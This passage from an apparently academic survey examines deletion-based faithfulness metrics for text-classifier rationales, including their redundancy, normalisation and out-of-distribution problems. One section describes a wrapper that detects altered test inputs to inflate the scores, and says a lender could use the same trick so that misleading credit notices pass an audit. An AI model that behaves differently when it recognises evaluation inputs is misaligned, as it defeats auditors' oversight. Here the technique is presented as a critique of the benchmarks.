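Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are also hard to use on a model that selects a rationale and then predicts from it alone. Running the predictor on the rationale gives the original prediction, so sufficiency is zero by design. For comprehensiveness, we have to decide which part of the model to rerun after deleting the rationale. If we run only the predictor, it receives the words that the selector rejected, which are unlike its training inputs. If we run the whole model, the selector chooses a new rationale from the remaining words, and the score measures how good that second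 rationale is.

The exemption still leaves out a useful comparison. On Movie Reviews, for instance, Brinner and Zarrieß found far lower comprehensiveness for the separate selector and predictor than for Shapley sampling on a standard classifier.

### Redundant evidence and long rationales

Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "wonderful". A classifier gives the positive class 0.90 if at least one of them is present and 0.50 otherwise. With ERASER's formulas, five possible rationales score as follows:

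| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 0 |
| "wonderful" | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" and "wonderful" | 0.40 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.40 |
| The whole review | 0.40 | 0 |

"Superb" and "the" have the same comprehensiveness, although "superb" is strong evidence and "the" is irrelevant. Deleting "superb" changes nothing because "wonderful" remains. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that a word did not matter or that the text contains a substitute for it. In a real example from Carton and colleagues, a comment contains two insults and the annotator marked only one. The marked insult has a reversed sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.001.

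Long documents often repeat their evidence. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, studied cancer pathology reports in which specialists had marked the words that identify where the cancer started. These words make up about 4% of a report, and their comprehensiveness is low. In a separate experiment, a classifier trained on reports without the marked words was right on 88.1% of the test reports, compared with 88.5% for one trained on complete reports. The specialists evidently marked one good statement of the diagnosis and left others unmarked, which explains the low comprehensiveness.

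The table also shows that neither score penalises length. The whole review scores as well as the two decisive words, and its normalised scores would both be 1. Adding words usually improves both scores, except when the added words count against the prediction. In the earlier example, extending the rationale from 20% to 50% of the text raised comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.38 and lowered sufficiency from 0.10 to 0.02.

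Rationales are therefore comparable only at similar lengths. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied the normalised scores to a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. MaRC, the mask-optimisation method, reached a sufficiency of 0.61 and a comprehensiveness of 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random scores. ISR, which tries several scoring methods on each text and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the output most, reached 0.28 and 0.62.

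However, the methods chose rationales of different lengths, and Namazov and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect the scores. In another test, they removed the same share of the text for every method and retrained the classifier. ISR did better than MaRC in this test, and plain attention did best. Retraining also changes the test in other ways, so length may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

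Carton and colleagues propose a way to tell irrelevant words in a rationale from redundant ones. They delete a growing random share of the rationale and plot normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the rationale consists of "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word leaves sufficiency unchanged but sharply lowers comprehensiveness, because the deleted word now counts as part of the remaining text. If the rationale contains many irrelevant words, both scores fall slowly. If its words work only together, as in "not bad", sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. By this test, human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks contain a lot of redundancy, while those for e-SNLI and MultiRC contain more words or sentences that depend on one another.

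### Comparing scores between models

Even a perfect explanation can get a mediocre score, depending on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two linear models that have four inputs, all set to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and their weights are the correct importance scores.

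Comprehensiveness is the average loss over all four steps when the inputs are deleted one at a time, starting with the most important. The losses are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the first model, an average of 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the second, an average of 0.90. Sufficiency is computed the same way but starting with the least important input, and it averages 0.50 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The second model does better on both scores only because it relies mostly on one input.

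The scores also depend on how a model combines its inputs. Two further models split the inputs into two pairs, worth 0.7 and 0.3. One model counts a pair's value if either input is present, as with "superb" and "wonderful", while the other requires both, as with "not bad". The table shows the best scores any ordering of the inputs can reach.

| Model | Best comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Best sufficiency (lower is better) |
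|---|---|---|
| Either member is enough | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Both members are necessary | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The null difference is 1 for all four models, so Carton and colleagues' correction would not change any of these scores. Edin and colleagues instead find the highest and lowest averages that any deletion order can produce for a given model and text, and rescale the score so that these become 1 and 0. The correct explanations of both linear models then get a perfect score. The exact version tries every order, and a 12-word text has about 479 million, so for longer texts they use a search that follows only the most promising ones.

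The limits also vary in practice. On one dataset, the highest possible average was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an unnormalised score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare unnormalised scores between models, for instance to show that a training method makes a model easier to explain. Rescaling matters less for comparing explanation methods on one model. It cannot change their order on a single text, but it can change their averages over many texts because it weights the texts differently.

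Carton and colleagues saw a similar effect with human rationales. In five of six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler classifiers. Their comprehensiveness was much higher for RoBERTa. One simple explanation is that the weaker models' confidence changes little whichever words the researcher deletes, which raises sufficiency and lowers comprehensiveness. RoBERTa's scores also kept changing during training after its accuracy had levelled off.

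Differences in confidence can also affect comparisons within a single model. Metzner and colleagues found that rationales for common cancer sites had higher reversed sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness than those for rare sites. They think this is probably because the model is more confident about classes it has seen often, not because the specialists marked the rationales differently.

### Other deletion measures

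Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with the effect of deleting each word is known as leave-one-out correlation. It would fail in the redundant review, because deleting either "superb" or "wonderful" alone has no effect. Serrano and Smith (2019) counted how many words they had to delete, in order of importance, before the decision changed. A lower count is better. The count doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the decision the same, and there is no count if the model makes the same decision on an empty text.

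DeYoung and colleagues preferred their own scores partly because they require less computation. Computing both scores at five levels takes ten extra runs of the model per text, whereas leave-one-out takes one for every token, or several thousand for an article in Evidence Inference.

Shanklin and colleagues list several more variants. Insertion measures start from an empty text and restore the words in order of importance, and a good ordering brings the model's confidence back quickly. Faithfulness correlation deletes random groups of words and tests whether the sum of each group's importance scores correlates with the loss of confidence. Unlike ERASER's averages, it depends on the size of the importance scores as well as their order. Some groups will contain both "superb" and "wonderful", so the measure can also detect an effect that deleting single words would miss.

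## Why deletion scores can mislead, and why metrics disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on how a model responds to a text with words missing. A classifier trained only on complete reviews may become less confident because such a text is unlike its training data, rather than because evidence was removed.

Suppose a classifier gives "The acting was superb from start to finish" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. If replacing "superb" with a neutral word would give 0.75 instead, the lost praise accounts for 0.20 of the drop and the broken sentence for 0.15. In practice, nobody knows this split, because no word is exactly neutral.

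Deleting random words for comparison, as DeYoung and colleagues did, is a partial check, because losing "superb" and losing "the" may disturb a sentence to different degrees. Kamp and colleagues compared deleting words with masking them and found that the two methods gave similar sufficiency scores for all four of their models. The choice between them may therefore matter little, but both produce unnatural text, so their agreement doesn't rule out the problem.

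*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that large language models may ignore the text and answer from what they learned in training. If a model learned the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article in training, deleting evidence from the article may not change its output. Comprehensiveness will then be low, which is correct because the model didn't use the evidence. But sufficiency will be nearly perfect for any rationale, even a random one.

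### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed remove and retrain (ROAR). This method deletes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on the modified training examples, and measures its accuracy on the modified test examples. Because the new model was trained on inputs with missing features, a fall in accuracy reflects lost information. On several image datasets, many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking.

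However, ROAR tests the data more than the original model. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the original classifier relies only on "superb". A faithful explanation highlights "superb". But when that word is removed from all the reviews, the retrained classifier learns to use "wonderful" and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. The cancer reports that Metzner and colleagues studied have this kind of redundancy.

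In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues raise two further objections. The model must be retrained for each explanation method and deletion level, so comparing four methods at five levels takes 20 new models. The retrained model can also learn to infer the label from the positions of the missing words, as a jointly trained predictor can. This keeps accuracy high, which makes the explanation look bad in ROAR but good in a version that retrains on only the selected words.

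They instead evaluate every explanation method with a single model trained, like EVAL-X, on random masks. They increase the share of top-ranked features kept from 0% to 100% and average the log-probability that the evaluation model gives to the correct label. This model learns how words relate to labels in the data, so the scores don't test the original classifier either.

This score can also favour a method that has access to the correct label. Jethani and colleagues prove that such a method's selections can predict the label better than the complete texts do, because it can leave out words that count against the label. Selections made without access to the label can't outperform the complete texts on average. The score therefore compares methods fairly only when they receive the same information.

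### Training the classifier on masked text

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) suggest adding randomly masked copies of the texts to the classifier's training data. Masked words are then ordinary input for the classifier, so the test can use the same model that the explanation is about. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) develop this idea into a fine-tuning procedure and apply it to 16 datasets.

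*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution, which is a list of importance scores, has to meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of a specified family of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered inputs changed in this way.

By this definition, no deletion-based explanation of an ordinary classifier is faithful, even if its scores happen to be right.

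Masked training can't assess a classifier that is already in use, because it produces a new model, which might rely on different words. Random masks also differ from the masks in a faithfulness test. Deleting a good rationale from a positive review removes all the praise and leaves everything else, which a random mask rarely does.

Madsen and colleagues found that explanation methods that use masking became consistently more faithful on their models, perhaps partly because the method and the test now measure nearly the same thing. Edin and colleagues mention critics who regard deletion metrics as explanation methods themselves, in which case a good score may only show that two methods are alike.

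### Filling the gap or removing part of a word

Another remedy fills the gap with likely words. *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model to generate replacements and averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by how likely each replacement is. Suppose the replacements for the blank in "The acting was ___" are "superb" (probability 0.3), "terrible" (0.3) and "fine" (0.4), and the classifier's outputs for the three sentences are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.60. The weighted average is 0.54, and the classifier has processed only natural sentences.

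However, a language model that fills in the deleted word can restore the evidence. Consider a review that reads "The audience gave it a standing ovation. The acting was superb." Suppose the classifier responds only to the word "superb" and gives 0.95 with it and 0.50 without it. If the language model predicts "superb" from the rest of the review with probability 0.8, and its other predictions leave the score at 0.50, the average score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. The score drops by only 0.09, although the classifier depended entirely on this word.

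Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove words partially by randomly blanking out some of the numbers in each word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance score. In the soft version of comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. The test therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Zhao and Aletras report that the more faithful explanation gets the better score more consistently under the soft metrics than under the originals.

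A vector with most of its numbers missing is still unlike anything in training. The amount removed also depends on the scale of the scores. If two methods rank the words identically, but one gives the top words scores near 0.9 and the other near 0.3, the test erases about three times as much of those words for the first method, which will probably get a higher comprehensiveness score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a version of the metric that corrects for the expected loss of information.

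### Raising the scores without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues exploit the difference between normal and shortened texts. They leave a classifier and its explanation method unchanged and wrap them in a program that works as follows:

1. A detector, itself a BERT model, decides whether the input is an original text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. In the last two cases, it also identifies the label that the rationale was meant to explain. With two labels, there are five possibilities.
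2. If the text is original, the classifier handles it as usual.
3. If the input is a rationale for some label, the program outputs a probability of 1 for that label.
4. If the input is a text without its rationale, the program outputs 0 for that label.

The detector is trained on the rationales and remainders that the explanation method produces from the training texts. The rationale is always the top 10% of the words. The table shows the scores before and after adding the wrapper, with sufficiency converted to ERASER's sign convention. The F1 scores for the labels did not change.

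| Explanation method | Movie Reviews: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Movie Reviews: sufficiency (lower is better) | BoolQ: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | BoolQ: sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
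| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

Randomly chosen words score far higher on comprehensiveness with the wrapper than LIME's words do without it. The wrapper's results are also close to the theoretical limit. If the classifier's confidence on the full text is *c*, comprehensiveness can't exceed *c* and sufficiency can't fall below *c* − 1, so comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is at most 1. For LIME with the wrapper on BoolQ, this difference is almost exactly 1.

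The gains in comprehensiveness are large everywhere, but sufficiency on Movie Reviews hardly changes except for random words. Hsia and colleagues explain that the classifier was already confident when it received the rationale alone, so sufficiency had little room to improve. The rows for random words are identical for the two datasets, although the classifiers' F1 scores are very different (92.4 and 58.4), so one row may be a copying error. The main result does not depend on these rows.

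On Movie Reviews, the detector chose the correct option out of five for 85% to 94% of inputs, depending on the explanation method, so a network can easily tell shortened texts from complete ones.

The wrapper matters even if nobody would build one in good faith, because researchers use benchmarks to decide which methods to develop further, and Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if efforts to raise its scores lead to real improvements. The wrapper also shows that training on shortened texts isn't enough to make the scores trustworthy. Its detector was trained on the same kinds of shortened text that appear in the test, so the combined system arguably meets the validity condition above. Whether the scores can be trusted also depends on which outputs the training rewards on those texts.

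### Raising EVAL-X scores with the predicted label

Hsia and colleagues also inflated the scores of EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks to detect rationales that encode the label. They call an explanation encoded if the predicted label is the only information it takes from the classifier. They count EVAL-X as detecting encoding if its accuracy on the rationales is more than 10% below the classifier's accuracy. They constructed encoded explanations for Movie Reviews in two ways.

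One method counts how often each word occurs under each label in the training texts. Once the classifier has predicted a label, the method selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%, and EVAL-X's accuracy on these selections rose with their length:

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

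From ten words on, EVAL-X did not detect the encoding.

The other method searches the review for a word from which EVAL-X predicts the desired label. With direct access to EVAL-X, one word is enough to match the classifier's accuracy. To test the method without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and combined their votes. The real EVAL-X was then right on 80.0% of the reviews with ten words, 83.0% with 50 and 91.0% with 100.

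The word-count method is weaker evidence against EVAL-X than it first appears, because it succeeds mostly by choosing informative words, not by signalling the label through their position. EVAL-X was built to check whether the selected words support the label by themselves, and a word like "superb" does support a positive label. The method still shows that a rationale can score well on EVAL-X without any connection to how the classifier reached its decision. The search method is closer to a real code for the label, because it can select any word the evaluator happens to respond to.

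### Putting different models on the same scale

Even without manipulation, the best and worst possible scores depend on the model, so Edin and colleagues normalise each score to its possible range. To find out how much this matters, they scored twelve language models with eight explanation methods on five datasets. The table shows Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

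| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mainly changes which model looks better explained, and mostly preserves how explanation methods rank within a model. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. The ranking of methods also changes somewhat on SNLI, so comparisons within one model aren't completely reliable. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in random seed.

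Scores can still differ widely between models after normalisation. On Yelp reviews, the best explanation method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that explanation methods don't account for, but they haven't tested this.

The approximate search for the limits takes *B* × *N*² runs of the model for a text of *N* words, where *B* is the number of deletion orders the search keeps at each step. For most datasets, a *B* of 5 was enough. A text of 100 words then takes 50,000 runs, or about a minute on a powerful graphics processor. On AG News, *B* had to be 1,000, so a text of typical length (37 words) takes about 1.4 million runs.

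Normalisation also does not solve the out-of-distribution problem, because the limits come from shortened texts too. The search for the deletion order with the most extreme effect may find one that makes the model behave erratically. The range would then partly measure how fragile the model is.

### Testing metrics against known answers

A fall in confidence can have several causes, so researchers need cases in which they already know what the model relied on. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) create such cases for text classification by inserting artificial words that determine the label into the data. They train a model that learns this shortcut, then check whether an explanation method ranks those words highest. The test doesn't delete any words, so it avoids the problem of broken text.

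Bastings and colleagues tested four classes of explanation methods on BERT and on a recurrent network. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts, so they recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model instead of relying on a general ranking. Because the shortcut words are planted and therefore known, the test could also be used to check a deletion metric, which is wrong if it scores an explanation without the shortcut word above one that includes it. But a planted word is much more decisive than most real evidence, so success on this test doesn't guarantee success on a review with mixed opinions.

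Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) test the metrics directly in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They define a metric's diagnosticity as

P(the metric prefers *u* to *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

In their tests, *u* comes from an explanation method and *v* consists of random importance scores. If a metric scores the real explanation better than the random one in 80 of 100 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had higher diagnosticity than the other metrics tested and needed fewer runs of the model.

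This is the best evidence for the two scores, but the standard is low. A metric that reliably separates real explanations from random ones may still be unable to rank two real ones. The test also assumes that the real explanation is more faithful, which may not always be true. In ERASER's results on e-SNLI, the words with the most attention supported the prediction less well than random words did.

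Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replace the random explanation with one that is wrong for a known reason. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they make one copy of a language model treat Berlin as the capital and another treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first copy, so a good metric applied to that copy should score it higher than the explanation that mentions London.

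They used this design on metrics for written explanations, not on deletion scores for rationales. Three of the metrics in the table apply to reasoning that the model writes before its answer:

- Filler tokens replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much the prediction changes.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning and expects the prediction to stay the same.
- CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation.

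The counterfactual edits metric applies to explanations written after the answer. It inserts a word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Each table cell shows diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
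| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

No metric was significantly better than guessing (0.50) on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.50 in five of eight cases. Filler tokens did very well on fact checking with one model but much worse than guessing with the other.

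The counterfactual edits metric gives only a yes or no, so both explanations usually get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Its zeros therefore don't mean that it always scored the wrong explanation higher. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the filler tokens metric to a yes or no, its score for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. The comparison with 0.50 is fair only for metrics that rarely produce ties.

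The known answers are also less certain for some tasks. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edits had worked by measuring how often an edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. This happened nearly always for fact checking but less than half the time for analogies, so the scores of 0.318 and 0.939 in the analogies column are hard to interpret.

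### When two correct measurements disagree

Two metrics can disagree even if every measurement is accurate. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank two explanations in opposite orders. They use a single small example to prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are rank-non-equivalent.

Infidelity measures the error of a list of importance scores over a chosen set of changes to the input. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. In the example, each change deletes one word.

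The input has four words, and the model gives the full text a score of 20. With some of the words missing, it gives these scores:

| Words present | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Deleting word 1 on its own lowers the score by 12, word 2 by 3, word 3 by 2, and word 4 by 1. Three explanations each assign importance scores to the words, and each explanation's rationale is the two words with the highest importance scores.

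| Importance scores | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Words 1 and 2 | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Words 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Words 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Words 2 and 3 score better than words 3 and 4 on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The first explanation scores best on infidelity, although its rationale is the worst of the three on both other metrics. The model behaves reasonably, since adding a word never lowers its score. Dividing both the model's scores and the importance scores by 20 would turn the model's scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

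### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three components of a metric. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the metric runs the model. The assessment determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the results into one number. They describe eight existing metrics in these terms, including the following:

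| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | How well the model's score holds up | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | How far the score falls | One comparison |
| Infidelity | A chosen set of changes | How closely the predicted change matches the actual one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of words replaced | The actual change, paired with the sum of the group's importance scores | Correlation |

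Even for the same classifier and text, the best explanation can depend on which changes to the input a metric tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that infidelity becomes a different metric when those changes differ. The classifier from earlier gives "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive, "good" 0.9, "not" 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. If the metric deletes only one word at a time, the best scores are −0.80 for "not" and −0.30 for "good". If it also deletes both words together and weights the three deletions equally, the best scores are −0.57 and −0.07.

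Some metrics set conditions that no explanation can meet. Edin and colleagues give the example of sensitivity-n, which requires the importance scores of the deleted words to add up to the change in output. In the review where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough, deleting one word changes nothing, so each needs a score of 0. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.40, so the two scores would also have to add up to 0.40.

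Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a rationale could mean either that the selected words were enough for the decision or that the decision depended on them. In the four-word example, words 2 and 3 fit the first interpretation better, and words 3 and 4 fit the second. In their view, the choice of which interpretation to test has to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

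### Letting the use decide

The case study concerns consumer credit in the United States, where a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which assign each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant.

The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to help the applicant qualify next time. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold rather than someone who qualified easily.

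Choosing reasons by Shapley value helps less when factors interact. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3, and recent credit applications by 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice limited to the top two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

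Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither factor would appear important. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Considering how an explanation will be used can therefore rule out some metrics without identifying a single correct one.

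Hsia and colleagues are more hopeful that better measurement can resolve the problem. They point to privacy research, where several definitions of privacy failed before researchers arrived at differential privacy, a mathematically rigorous limit on what published results can reveal about any one person. They think a similarly rigorous measure might capture some useful notion of which words matter.

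Better measurement would help with some disagreements. If two metrics differ only because one deletes words and the other masks them, a model that handles missing words properly could make them agree. But better measurement would not help with the four-word example, where the rankings conflict even though all the scores are exact. Differential privacy also leaves its users a choice, since they have to decide how strict the limit should be.

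A metric that is justified by its use can still be manipulated. For all eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues describe, the only information taken from the model is its scores for the original input and for altered ones. A lender whose notices had to pass such a test could add a detector for altered applications to its model, as Hsia and colleagues did for film reviews, and get good scores for notices that give misleading reasons. An auditor would therefore need to inspect the model itself or keep the altered inputs hard to recognise, whichever metric they used.

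## Agreement with human rationales and use to people

Researchers compute deletion scores by rerunning the model. To measure plausibility, they usually compare the rationale with words that people have marked, which doesn't require running the model. A slower and more expensive method is to show people the rationales and test what they can do with them.

### Three overlap scores

DeYoung and colleagues measure agreement with human markings in three ways. Token-level F1 combines precision *P*, the share of selected words that people marked, with recall *R*, the share of marked words that the model selected:

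F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Span-level F1 compares spans of words instead of single words. The intersection over union (IOU) of two spans is the number of words in both divided by the number in either. A selected span counts as correct if its IOU with a marked span is more than 0.5. Precision and recall are then calculated over spans.

Suppose an annotator marks "real delight" as the reason for a positive label in "The plot drags but the acting is a real delight".

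| Words the model selects | Token F1 | IOU with "real delight" | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "real delight" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "a real delight" | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "is a real delight" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "plot" and "real delight" | 0.80 | 0 and 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "delight" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

One extra word lowers token F1 to 0.80, whichever word it is. Span F1 also depends on where the word stands. Adding "a" doesn't change span F1, but adding "is" as well lowers it to zero, because the overlap is then 0.5, which is not above the threshold. The word "plot" forms a second span that matches nothing, so only half of the selected spans are correct. When the marked phrase is short, a single function word can therefore determine whether the selected span counts as a match.

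Methods that only score words need a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision as the cut-off falls. If people marked "delight" and "real", and a method ranks "delight" first, "drags" second and "real" third, precision is 1 at "delight" and 2/3 at "real". A common way to compute the area is to average these two values, which gives 0.83. In a long text, a random ranking scores about the share of words that people marked, so 0.3 would be good on BoolQ but unimpressive on e-SNLI.

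### How far people agree with one another

A human rationale is a useful reference only if another person would have marked roughly the same words. DeYoung and colleagues checked this with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Dataset | Cohen's κ | Token F1 | Texts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 |
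| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 |

They call this substantial agreement or better, but the figures for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI overstate it, because they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. The highest figure, for FEVER, is based on 24 texts. Evidence Inference has no figure because they did not have several doctors mark the same articles.

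The F1 column gives a rough idea of how high a model could score. On Movie Reviews, even the model that Brinner and Zarrieß trained on human highlights reached 0.514, far below the 0.80 for people, so disagreement between annotators explains only part of the gap.

High agreement can also result from the instructions given to annotators. Besides restricting highlights in neutral pairs to the hypothesis, the e-SNLI rules required at least one highlighted word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. Take a neutral pair with the premise "A woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A woman is holding a red umbrella". An annotator can mark "red", but not the umbrella in the premise, whose colour isn't given. If a classifier compares the two umbrellas, a faithful rationale would include the one in the premise and lose precision for it. Carton and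 colleagues found that human rationales cover close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones, probably partly because of these rules.

People agree less when the label itself is a matter of judgement. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports Krippendorff's α, which has the same end points as κ, for two hate speech datasets. For HateXplain, with three annotators per post, α is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. For a Portuguese dataset annotated by two experts, it is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. Muscato and colleagues object to the usual majority vote because it turns a real difference of opinion into one supposedly correct rationale. They suggest weighting each word by how many annotators chose it.

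Kamp and colleagues merged the HateXplain markings in two other ways, keeping either every word that any annotator marked or only the words that all of them marked. The larger set had better sufficiency with all four of their models. This is only weak evidence that the disputed words are informative, since longer rationales usually score better on sufficiency anyway.

### Human rationales in the deletion tests

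Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often don't do well in deletion tests, though a gold standard for explanations should. With RoBERTa, the comprehensiveness of human rationales was only between 0.3 and 0.5 across six datasets.

Two of Carton and colleagues' examples show why we can't tell from a bad score alone whether the annotator or the model made the mistake. In the first, a FEVER text gives 1997 as the release year of the album *No Way Out*, and the claim is that the album came out that year. The annotator's rationale mistakenly leaves out the title, so nothing in it connects the date to the album, and its sufficiency (in the version where higher is better) is 0.005. In the second, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked these two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but their sufficiency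 is 0.002. Carton and colleagues blame the model, which has not learned the rule that a person would apply.

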